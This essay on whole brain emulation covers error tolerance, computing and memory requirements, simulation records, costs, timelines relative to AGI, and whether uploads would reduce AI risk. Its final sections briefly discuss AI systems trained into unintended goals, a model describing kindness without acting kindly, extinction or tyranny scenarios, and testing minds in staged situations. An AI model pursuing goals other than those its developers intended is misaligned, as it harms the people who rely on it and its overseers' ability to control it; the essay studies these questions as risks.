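Any emulation will contain errors, but there are good reasons to think brains could tolerate many small ones. Brains work with unreliable synapses and dying cells, and Parkinson's disease usually becomes noticeable only after roughly half of the dopamine-producing neurons in one region have died. Artificial neural networks often keep working when engineers delete many of their connections or round off the strengths of the rest. Worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40% to 50% of their synaptic connections and still show typical worm behavior.

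Independent errors tend to cancel out. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs and the model gets each one wrong by about 20%, some too high and some too low. The total will be wrong by only about 0.2%. But if the model makes every input 2% too strong, the total will be 2% too high, which is ten times worse.

The most worrying errors in an emulation are systematic. If researchers misunderstand one receptor, the model will be wrong wherever that receptor occurs. Drugs and diseases show how much this can matter. A typical dose of LSD, about 100 micrograms, can drastically change what a person sees, feels and believes for several hours. If one microgram of it reaches the brain, that is only about 20 molecules per synapse. An underactive thyroid can make someone slow, forgetful and depressed without rewiring the brain, and a mutation in a single gene causes Huntington's disease, which can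 change personality as well as movement.

Errors with such large effects should be easy to catch if they are always present. LSD also changes how small groups of neurons behave in a dish, so a model whose neurons all acted as if they were on LSD would fail a comparison with living tissue. Errors in a signal that matters only during stress, sleep or grief are harder to catch, because a test has to create those conditions to reveal them. Long-term errors in plasticity could be harder still to notice, since an upload might seem normal for a week and then slowly change.

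How much error is tolerable also depends on the goal. A generic emulation can differ from any real brain as long as it stays within the range of healthy ones, and the variation between worms suggests that this range is wide. An upload has to preserve what makes one person different from another. Even genetically identical fruit flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right, so differences too small to show up in a species-wide test may be the ones an upload needs. A project could therefore make a healthy, intelligent human emulation without reproducing the person whose brain it scanned.

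Researchers can measure some of this before they have a complete brain to copy. Carboncopies Foundation proposes building virtual brain tissue in which every parameter is known, producing artificial scans and recordings from it, and asking teams to reconstruct the original. Comparing their reconstructions with the original would show which errors a method makes and whether they cancel out or add up. The test can't reveal a biological mechanism that the designers of the virtual tissue didn't know to include, so researchers will still have to make the final check against living worms, fish and flies.

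## The computing power an emulation needs

Besides a complete brain map and the right rules for its neurons, an emulation needs a computer that can run the model. Computers that could run a moderately detailed model of a human brain already exist or nearly do. One such emulation would need tens of thousands of today's AI chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. If emulation depends on finer detail, it could need thousands or millions of times more computing power.

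### How to calculate the requirement

The usual method multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s needed = number of units × updates per second × operations per update

Synapses matter most because a human brain has about 170 trillion of them, or 2,000 for every neuron. In a simple model, each synapse might need 1,000 updates a second and 10 operations per update:

1.7 × 10^14 × 1,000 × 10 = 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s

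Neurons account for at most 0.2% of the total computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates of 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, so 86 billion of them need at most 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

Their more detailed scenario divides each neuron into five compartments and calculates the currents through the ion channels in each one. Each synapse also has a stock of resources that runs down with use and then recovers. The model updates everything 10,000 times a second:

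Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 10,000 × 8 = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 10,000 × 345 = 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, the figure in the data published with the report, and synapses account for 98% of it.

A faithful emulation could need more computing power, because the scenario omits long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and non-neuronal cells. Highly detailed models might also need hundreds of compartments per neuron. Using 500 instead of five would raise the total to about 4.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s if the computation per neuron grows in proportion. The estimate also excludes the computing needed to fit the model to experimental data, which Zanichelli and colleagues think is too variable to estimate.

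Simulating the body and its surroundings takes little computing power by comparison. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate around 10^14 FLOP/s for a full body simulation and several times that for a convincing environment, together less than 0.01% of the detailed total.

### The 2008 estimates and today's hardware

The 2008 roadmap estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain at each level of detail. It used two trends, a slower one for ordinary computers and a faster one for supercomputers.

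| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Year, slower trend | Year, faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4: spiking neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5: ion channels and voltages | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6: small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7: proteins | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8: protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2100 | 2052 |
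| 10: single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2201 | 2111 |

A project with $1 billion could afford the same computing power about 19 years earlier on the slower trend, or 11 years earlier on the faster one.

So far the slower trend has been more accurate. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. At $25,000 each, $1 million buys 40 of them, or 2.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is enough for level 3 but about 370 times too little for level 4, which the faster trend predicted $1 million would buy in 2019. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, but not nearly enough to close that gap. A billion dollars' worth of H100s would be fast enough for level 4 but about 3,700 times too slow for level 5.

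The roadmap's numbers are rough. Its inputs for level 4, which include 10^15 connections, multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s, not the 10^18 it gives. For level 5, it says that simulating one compartment for a millisecond takes 1,000 operations, but then multiplies by 10,000 updates a second rather than 1,000, so the result may be ten times too high.

The roadmap's level 5 figure is also about 700 times the 2025 estimate for the detailed scenario, although both model ion channels and voltages. This is mostly because the roadmap assumed 10^15 compartments, while the 2025 estimate assumed five for each of 86 billion neurons, or 4.3 × 10^11. "Level 5" covers models that need very different amounts of computing power, and nobody knows how many compartments an emulation needs.

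### Why memory is the tighter limit

The arithmetic alone in the detailed scenario would need about 209,000 H100s, or roughly half as many if 16-bit numbers are precise enough. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a cluster like xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, could handle it, but they rely on its theoretical peak of over 10^20 FLOP/s. The chips reach that speed only with special hardware for multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, as AI models do, which doesn't suit a brain's sparse, irregular connections. Without that hardware, the cluster manages about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, slightly less than the scenario needs.

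Moving the data from memory to the processors is much harder. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the computer reads every synapse 10,000 times a second, it has to move 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, so the emulation would need nine million chips, over 40 times as many as the arithmetic requires.

This "memory wall" has been getting worse. Every two years, peak computing speed has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, arithmetic becomes about 240 times faster, memory about ten times and links about five times.

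Better software can avoid most of the traffic. If neurons fire about once a second on average, a synapse receives no spike in 9,999 of every 10,000 steps. An event-driven program updates it only when a spike arrives, calculating in one go how it has changed since the last one. If that takes 100 operations, all the synapses together need only 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The detailed neurons still need updating at every step, because their voltages change continuously. Zanichelli and colleagues say event-driven synapses would reduce the total by "several orders of magnitude", but by their own figures the neurons alone need 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the total can't fall by more than a factor of about 47.

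The computer still has to store the idle synapses. At 16 bytes each, they fill 2.7 million gigabytes, the memory of 34,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each or 9,400 newer chips with 288 gigabytes each. Simulating long-term plasticity could double that amount, while storing numbers less precisely or deleting the weakest synapses would reduce it. Schons gives a similar estimate of 20,000 GPUs (the graphics chips used for AI), although he assumes the simplest possible neurons.

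Links between chips are another limit. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) call sending spikes between machines the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. Spikes make very small messages that must go to many places. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured an average message of 357 bytes in a human-scale simulation, but network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent separately, such messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity, so CerebroSim bundles those going the same way.

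Even so, the simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s on 18,432 nodes (the separate computers in a supercomputer) of LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen. Those nodes have a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s at high precision, so the program used around 1% of it. A computer whose peak speed seems sufficient can therefore be far too slow in practice.

### The largest simulations so far

| Simulation | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
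|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, human scale, 2024 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion, simple | 47.8 trillion | 560 |
| Random network on Leonardo, 2025 | 1,024 GPUs | 230 million, simple | 2.6 trillion | 11,250 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 145,728 nodes | 9 million, detailed | 26 billion | 2,900 |
| CerebroSim on LineShine, 2026 | 18,432 nodes | 86 billion, simple | 100 trillion | 1,160 |

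The Fudan run shows how limited memory is. Its GPUs had 16 gigabytes each, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier paper on the same platform. That is less than five bytes per synapse, even though the run simulated far fewer synapses than a real brain has. Golosio and colleagues note that the program does not store information about individual synapses. Schons reports that the run took 120 seconds of computing per second of brain time. An early version of the team's paper, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), gives 65 seconds when neurons fired seven times a second on average. The speed of such a program depends partly on how active the neurons are, which may explain some of the difference.

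CerebroSim has twice as many synapses. As in the Fudan model, the wiring between small regions is inferred from MRI scans. Within those constraints, the strengths and delays of individual synapses are drawn at random and never change. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they think there is too little biological evidence to model it across a whole brain.

Random wiring can also save memory, because the computer can regenerate synapses from a random seed instead of storing them. In a test on part of the model, Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 22% of the original, mostly by regenerating synapses whenever a spike had to cross them. Izhikevich's 2005 simulation also generated its wiring as it ran. The computer running an upload must store the synapses, because they have to match those in one person's brain and change as the upload learns.

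The simulation on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, has far fewer neurons but models each one in much more detail. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes it as a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex" with 86 connected regions. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex at the level of synapses, so the simulation doesn't copy any mouse's actual wiring.

A human-scale run on JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, was still a projection in 2025. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that researchers had shown a network on the machine could match the human cortex's 20 billion neurons. But the largest network that Golosio and colleagues ran had 230 million neurons and used a different supercomputer, Leonardo. To estimate what larger machines could hold, they had four GPUs build their share of a much bigger network without running it. The network was also random, so it is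 a good test of the software but doesn't model a real person's cortex.

In 2006, researchers simulated 22 million neurons with six compartments each, more than twice as many neurons as in the later Fugaku model, so a higher neuron count isn't necessarily progress towards emulation. Adding neurons with guessed properties may still be useful for studying epilepsy, as Feng and colleagues intend, or for finding out what computers can handle.

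### Running faster than real time

The largest simulations have run slower than a brain, although computers are so much faster than neurons that one might expect an emulation to think thousands of times faster than a person. Even a model of 4.1 million neurons from the visual areas of a macaque's cortex took about 15 seconds to simulate one second of brain time on 32 older GPUs.

An emulation's speed is limited because each step depends on the one before. In the detailed scenario, a step covers 0.1 milliseconds, so at natural speed the computer has 100 microseconds to finish it. With 20,000 H100s, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes about 11 microseconds at 16-bit precision. At five times natural speed, a step has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for synapses and communication. At ten times natural speed, a step has to finish in 10 microseconds,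 which is less than the neuron updates alone take.

More chips would shorten the calculation but not the time a message takes to travel. On LineShine, a message takes about a microsecond to cross one network link, which is as long as an entire simulation step at 100 times natural speed. This is easier to accommodate because spikes in real brains also take time to travel along axons. In CerebroSim the average delay is 76 steps, so most messages can take more than one step to arrive without affecting the result. Custom hardware would also help, as would putting neurons with short delays between them on the same chip.

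A modest speed-up looks realistic on current chips, but a thousandfold one does not. If emulation arrives when available computing power far exceeds what one emulation needs, its owners could run many copies more easily than very fast ones.

### What an hour of emulated life would cost

Renting 20,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 per hour, or about $350 million for a year of continuous life. That is far more than almost any human worker earns, which matters for plans to use uploads in AI safety research. The cost depends heavily on the assumptions:

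| Assumptions | Cost per hour of emulated life |
|---|---|
| 20,000 GPUs at $2 an hour, natural speed | $40,000 |
| 10,000 GPUs | $20,000 |
| 40,000 GPUs | $80,000 |
| 20,000 GPUs, five times natural speed | $8,000 |
| 20,000 GPUs, 1/65th of natural speed | $2.6 million |
| 20,000 GPUs bought for $25,000 each and used for four years | $14,000, plus power and other running costs |

Memory determines how many chips an emulation needs, and at natural speed the chips' processors are idle much of the time. Running the emulation faster uses this idle capacity, so each hour of emulated life costs less.

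The median Metaculus forecast for the first emulation was $7,620 per hour, with a range from $138 to $381,000. Most of the costs in the table fall within that range, but they use today's prices, and the median forecast date for a full emulation was 2073. A cost of $40,000 would have to halve only once every 20 years to reach $7,620 by then.

If computing instead continued to get ten times cheaper every 6.4 years, as in the roadmap's slower trend, $7,620 an hour in 2073 would rent about 6 × 10^24 FLOP/s. That is hundreds of thousands of times more than the detailed scenario needs, and close to the roadmap's estimate for level 6. The forecasters may expect emulation to need the detail of level 6, or computing to improve much more slowly. Or they may not have compared the cost with the date.

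### Matching a brain without copying it

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. This is 14,000 times less than the detailed scenario requires, but it is not an estimate for emulation. The software could work in a completely different way from a brain, so it wouldn't have to keep track of 170 trillion synapses.

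Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap includes an older estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He compared the retina with computer programs that process images about as well, then scaled up the computing they needed to the size of the brain, which gave 10^14 instructions per second. Nobody could use those programs to recover what a particular retina was doing, let alone what a particular person remembered.

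About 15 H100s, which rent for roughly $30 an hour in total, can perform 10^15 operations per second. If Carlsmith is right, AI as capable as a person could cost around a thousandth as much to run as an upload on 20,000 GPUs. But his estimate is little help in predicting when uploads will arrive. Supercomputers first reached 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, and that didn't make it possible to emulate a human brain.

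## Whether advanced AI comes first, and how it would change the date

AGI will very probably arrive before the first human upload. Metaculus forecasters give emulation only a 1% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence, and according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, researchers also tend to expect AGI first. AGI could then bring the first upload forward by decades, but the upload would probably still come more than a few months after AGI, because chemistry, cell growth and animal tests take time.

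### Bostrom and Hanson on which comes first

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that progress towards emulation would probably produce neuromorphic AI before a complete emulation. Neuromorphic AI uses working principles from the brain without copying any individual brain. Its developers can take one useful principle and ignore the rest, whereas an emulation has to get nearly everything right, including the wiring, the receptors and the rules of learning. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* similarly argues that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would mostly help AI.

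Hanson expected emulation to come first because he thought ordinary AI was progressing so slowly. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he called emulations "a good guess" for the source of the next transition as disruptive as farming or industry, "sometime in the next century". He had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in 20 years, and most said 5% to 10%. At that pace, the rest would take two to four centuries. In 2019 he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

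Hanson's later statements are less committed to emulation. A post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* predicts an economy dominated by AI within the next few centuries, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms". In a 2026 comment reprinted in Zvi's *AI #170*, he compared language models to research assistants who sit beside him all the time. He wrote that they "can't be trusted on their own" but give decent first drafts and feedback. He was still presenting his emulation scenario that year, in a recorded talk for the Foresight Institute, *The Age of EM* (2026).

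### What AI progress to late 2026 does to these views

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In METR's original results, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

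Models do worse at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America also reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

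AI is nevertheless speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. After that estimate came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all moved their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI.

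Others expect advanced AI later. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* notes that AI still struggles to run a business and gives four reasons why long timelines remain possible. Even long AI timelines are short compared with those for emulation. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plots the median dates of 15 researchers and groups on a chart that ends in 2046. Schons's estimate of the late 2040s is the earliest detailed one for a human emulation.

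Hanson's argument has fared badly. For emulation to come first, AI would have to stall for at least 20 years, and for nearly a century if the neuroscientists' median of 2125 is right. He could reply that METR's tasks are a poor sample of what people do at work, and the weak results on judgement lend some support to that objection. But this would hardly explain a century's delay in reaching AGI, only a delay of some years.

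Bostrom was right that AI would get ahead of emulation, but so far developers have built the leading models with little help from recent neuroscience. His argument about partial knowledge of the brain is therefore still untested, and it matters mainly for judging whether emulation research would speed up AI.

### Which parts of the work AI could speed up

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (Dalrymple, Sandberg and colleagues, 2023) discusses the order in which AI will speed up the steps toward whole-brain emulation. The first is tracing neurons through images, which deep learning began to accelerate in 2017. The second is building a model of neural activity from a brain map. After that, AI could steer the microscope, aiming its beams where they will reveal most, so that each image needs less time or equipment. Designing better microscopes and tissue-preparation machines would be harder.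 The hardest step to automate would be running the factories that make the microscopes, along with handling repairs and replacement parts.

AI also helps find errors. If a model of brain tissue predicts activity that the living tissue doesn't show, the program may contain a bug, the scan may be poor, or the recording may be wrong. AI agents could check all three at once. But the model may also lack something that nobody thought to measure, such as a receptor or a signal from non-neuronal cells. One participant in the discussion worried that researchers would keep adjusting parameters until a wrong model fitted the data. Noticing that something is missing takes a kind of judgement that METR found to be weak in current AI models.

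Speeding up everything else would still help. A team that now runs into such a puzzle a few times a week could reach several a day if AI handled all the routine work in between.

Simulation might replace some laboratory work. Researchers could learn how synapses change over hours and days by growing neurons in a dish, stimulating them, and then destroying them to read out their molecules. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary. Simulating the molecules of a synapse currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, but it shows the whole process instead of one moment. A very capable AI could find cheaper ways to simulate, but it can't make a neuron grow much faster.

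Robots could take over handling the tissue. The same essay estimates that scanning a human brain in one year with expansion microscopy would take 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Much of their work would be repetitive, such as embedding, staining and mounting over a million small blocks.

### Dalrymple's plan for a ten-year deadline

The best-known attempt to plan uploading around AI progress comes from David Dalrymple, then at Oxford. According to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), he asked how uploading could succeed if advanced AI were only ten years away. He rejected electron microscopy and "neural dust", tiny implants that would transmit readings from neurons by ultrasound. He preferred expansion microscopy with fluorescent antibodies because it can show which receptors are at each synapse.

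His plan would avoid the need to record a whole human brain, which nobody can do. Researchers would record activity in small living slices of human brain or in organoids, which are clumps of nerve tissue grown from human cells, then preserve and scan the same pieces. With enough pairs of recordings and scans, AI could learn to predict activity from structure and fill in the parameters for a whole brain that researchers had only scanned. Dalrymple called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

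Unlimited funding is a large condition, as the arithmetic he later did with Sandberg and others shows:

1,400 cm³ of tissue, expanded 11-fold in each direction = 1.9 m³

1.9 m³ ÷ 10^-14 m³ per second = 1.9 × 10^14 microscope-seconds

To finish the scan in ten years, a project would need about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. That microscope count now looks too high, because LICONN, the expansion method published in 2025, is over five times as fast per microscope even without better optics. At that speed, the scan would need about 90,000.

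X-rays from particle accelerators might be able to scan a brain with 300 beamlines for about $3 billion. But X-rays reveal very few kinds of molecule, so this works only if the size and shape of a synapse are enough to predict its receptors. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the proteins in neurons' membranes, and Dalrymple put the chance that these proteins would be a blocker at about 70%.

Robert McIntyre of Nectome, another speaker at the workshop, was far more optimistic. He discussed uploading a human brain within five years and thought that scanning every synapse could take one year and cost under $100 million, less than a thousandth of Dalrymple's figure for microscopes alone. Three and a half years later, nobody has scanned even a whole mouse brain in that detail.

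Dalrymple's ten-year period ends in 2033. Spending on emulation is still only in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and a ten-year scan started now would end in 2036, three years too late. The plan is now more useful as a description of what AGI might do than as a way to get uploads before AGI.

### The steps that AI can't skip

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* asks how soon uploads could follow if AGI arrived tomorrow and quickly led to superintelligence. It assumes that tracing and proofreading become almost free and that AI designs all the experiments as well as possible. These steps remain:

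| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature, and researchers need two to four batches |
| Testing the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | A scan takes weeks, and fixing each mistake takes weeks to months more |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation takes several weeks, and imaging depends on the number of microscopes |

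The steps mostly have to happen in this order, because a mouse emulation can't test rules that nobody has worked out yet, and it would be reckless to destroy a human brain with a method that had failed on mice. The steps add up to 7 to 20 months. The essay gives about 6 months as the most optimistic total and more than 12 as realistic.

A better scanning method probably wouldn't avoid the wait. The essay estimates that a human brain's wiring contains about two petabytes of information, spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue in details 15 nanometres across. No known signal could carry that much out of a living brain without damaging it. Superintelligent AI might find one, but it would face physical limits as well as engineering problems.

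Building the microscopes may take longer than the essay allows. With the fast optics that nobody has yet combined with LICONN, imaging a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in two to four months would require 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes. By the essay's estimate, the world makes a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds each year. Factories would have to produce more than a century's worth of microscopes at that rate while the neurons were growing and the mice were being tested. The machines are fairly simple, and a world with AGI might build them in time, but only if someone spent about $10 billion and placed the orders early.

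Caution would add more time. Errors in the rules for learning may take months to show, and observing six months of a mouse's behavior takes six months. Researchers might also want to succeed with monkeys before trying a human. The estimate starts when AI is capable enough and someone decides to use it for brain emulation. If AGI as good as human researchers takes five years to become much better than them, or if nobody is interested at first, the delay will be longer.

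A minimum of about a year therefore seems reasonable, and two to five years is a better guess for a well-funded project with superintelligent help. The Metaculus forecasters who gave only a 1% chance of uploading within five years of AGI may expect AGI to remain near human level for a while, or may doubt that anyone will make uploading a priority.

### Why Schons expects less from AI

Schons thinks AI will speed up some parts of the work enormously, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with dozens of steps that depend on each other. An invented example shows why. Suppose 60% of the time in a project goes on analysis and 40% on physical work, and AI makes the analysis 100 times faster. The project then takes

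0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 100 = 0.406

of the original time, so it is only about 2.5 times as fast. A human emulation that would have taken 22 years from 2026 would take nine.

His other reasons are that researchers learn much of the craft over years at the bench and never write it down, that the equipment is expensive, and that experiments on human brain tissue raise ethical questions that take time to settle. He also says biology may turn out more complicated than expected. If a model needs hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few, for example, every scan will need many more rounds of staining.

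These reasons are convincing for AI that assists human scientists but weaker for AI that replaces them. Such AI could run thousands of experiments in parallel, choose experiments so well that fewer rounds are needed, and share what one robot learns with all the others. In the example, also cutting the physical work to a quarter would make the project over nine times as fast. Schons and the essay both predict that physical work will be the bottleneck. They differ mainly in how capable they assume the AI is, and so in how much physical work they predict will remain.

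### A worked example of the combined chance

The following numbers are invented for illustration, though the first matches what the neuroscientists' answers imply. Suppose there is:

- a 30% chance of a human emulation before 2100 without AGI's help
- an 80% chance of AGI by 2060
- a 60% chance that AGI, if it arrives by then, leads to a human emulation by 2100

AGI then has a 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% chance of producing an emulation. If the two routes are independent, emulation fails to arrive only when both fail:

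1 − (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.48) = 1 − 0.70 × 0.52 = 0.636

The chance before 2100 is about 64%, more than twice what it was without AGI. Other inputs give other answers:

| Without AGI's help | AGI by 2060 | AGI leads to emulation | Combined chance before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 60% | 64% |
| 10% | 80% | 60% | 53% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 51% |
| 30% | 95% | 60% | 70% |
| 30% | 80% | 20% | 41% |
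| 30% | 80% | 90% | 80% |

The third input matters most and is the hardest to estimate. AGI in 2060 would leave 40 years before 2100 for steps that might take two to five, so there would probably be enough time. A low estimate would require believing that emulation is impossible or that something will stop people from doing it.

Both routes fail if emulation is impossible, so they aren't independent. If all three inputs assume emulation is possible, multiplying the combined chance by the neuroscientists' median estimate of 62% cuts it to about 39%.

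A catastrophe could also prevent emulation by either route. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will lead to human extinction before anyone is uploaded can't set the third input above 70%. The formula assumes that neuroscientists still have their original 30% chance of success whenever AGI fails to produce an emulation. If AGI instead ended their work in all those cases, the result would be 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.30, or 54%.

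Governments might prohibit uploading because it destroys the original brain, or because they don't want copies of people. A ban on advanced AI could also hold back uploading by depriving researchers of AI's help, though it would give neuroscientists more time to develop uploading before advanced AI arrives.

Lack of demand may be the most likely obstacle. At the 2023 workshop, Jacob Cannell argued that emulations must cost no more than AGI to be worth using as workers. At around $40,000 an hour, they would cost far more, and AGI would already be doing the work. But Cannell also named another motive, the wish to go on living. AI workers don't satisfy that wish, and a society made rich by AGI could easily afford emulations. This is a good reason to expect some emulations eventually, though they might come decades after they become possible.

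### Three orders of arrival

What uploads would change depends on when they arrive relative to AGI more than on the calendar year.

*Uploads well before AGI* means that uploads arrive at least five years before AGI, long enough for people to put them to work while human-level intelligence still comes only from brains or emulations of them. This was Hanson's scenario. It now requires AI progress to stall or governments to halt it for decades, or a breakthrough in emulation that almost nobody expects.

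*Uploads soon after AGI* means that the first upload arrives within about five years of AGI, for example in 2036 if AGI arrives in 2033. This requires capable AI, a lot of money and someone who wants uploads urgently. The category also includes a first upload that comes only a year or two before AGI, since people would have almost no time to use it before AGI arrived.

*Uploads long after AGI* means that the first upload comes more than five years after AGI, or never. For example, AGI might arrive in 2033 and the first upload in 2070, because AGI stayed near human level, a ban delayed uploading, or nobody with enough money was interested. By then AI would have been doing most of the world's intellectual work for decades, and people or AI systems would already have made most of the decisions that uploads might have influenced.

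## Whether earlier uploads would lower the risk from AI

Uploads would be most likely to lower the risk from AI if they arrived years before AGI and worked on making it safe. But AGI will very probably come first, and in that case developing uploads sooner would rarely make AI safety work less urgent.

The original case for uploads as a safety measure comes from a talk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, by Salamon and Shulman, describes a world with uploads as unstable. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so AGI would soon follow unless someone stopped the research for good. Salamon and Shulman thought the world would eventually settle into extinction, totalitarianism, or a controlled or uncontrolled explosion of machine intelligence.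 On this view, uploads are worth having if they improve the odds of a good outcome, which Salamon thought they probably would.

### Human values

An AI gets its goals from training, which may not produce the ones its developers intended. An upload would start with a person's goals, including whatever concern that person had for other people. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true human emulation would be mostly aligned with human interests, and that the danger from AGI makes the risks of emulation well worth taking.

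However, human values don't guarantee good conduct. In *The strategic picture*, a chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that people can be selfish and cruel. Even a virtuous person's actions would be hard to predict after they became far more intelligent and had a chance to dominate the world. AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* adds that great power has tended to corrupt people.

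A human dictator also depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but an upload that could staff an army with its own copies would not have this constraint. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how copies of one tested mind could fill a country's military, bureaucracy and police, with one copy watching each of the remaining residents. Such a force could protect either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

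Human values offer some protection against goals that leave no room for people, such as those of Bostrom's hypothetical AI that cares only about paperclips. An upload with a terrible character might enslave people, but it is less likely than such an AI to kill everyone for raw materials. Uploads' human values are therefore a stronger reason to expect a lower risk of extinction than a lower risk of tyranny.

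All this assumes that the copy is accurate. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom predicted that a cruder technology would come before faithful emulation and produce "a distorted human-ish mind". *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* warns that small errors in the model could leave an upload "effectively drunk or insane".

Researchers might use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that this weakens the case for safety, because it is much easier to train a model to be competent than to be human. The resulting emulation might resemble the original person for 30 seconds and then slowly become more alien.

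The 2026 essay also questions whether even a perfect copy would be more trustworthy than an AI. Developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an upload, and they will have put far more effort into designing and testing it. Shulman's paper partly answers this by explaining that the owners of an upload could put copies of it through staged situations, watch the software react, and restart from the same saved state as often as they liked. They would also know how the person had behaved for decades before the scan. But neither the tests nor the person's history would show how the upload would behave with unprecedented power, and AI has the same problem.

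A more modest idea is to study an upload as a working example of human values and use the findings to train AI. The essay doubts that this is necessary, because language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without destroying their brains. These are good ways to find out what people value, but they help less with getting AI to act on those values, since a model can describe kindness accurately without acting kindly. Studying an upload might help with that, but only if the upload arrived before developers had trained the AI.

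### Copies, speed and time to think

Suppose a company learns to upload people six months before anyone else. Bostrom imagines that its uploads are cooperative, patient and focused on safety, and that they run 100,000 times faster than a brain. They would have 50,000 years of their own time to work out how to build safe AI before any rival uploads appeared. Salamon and Shulman give a milder example based on the four-year lead that they say the United States had in building the atomic bomb. With a lead that long, uploads running at 1,000 times natural speed would have 4,000 years of their own time.

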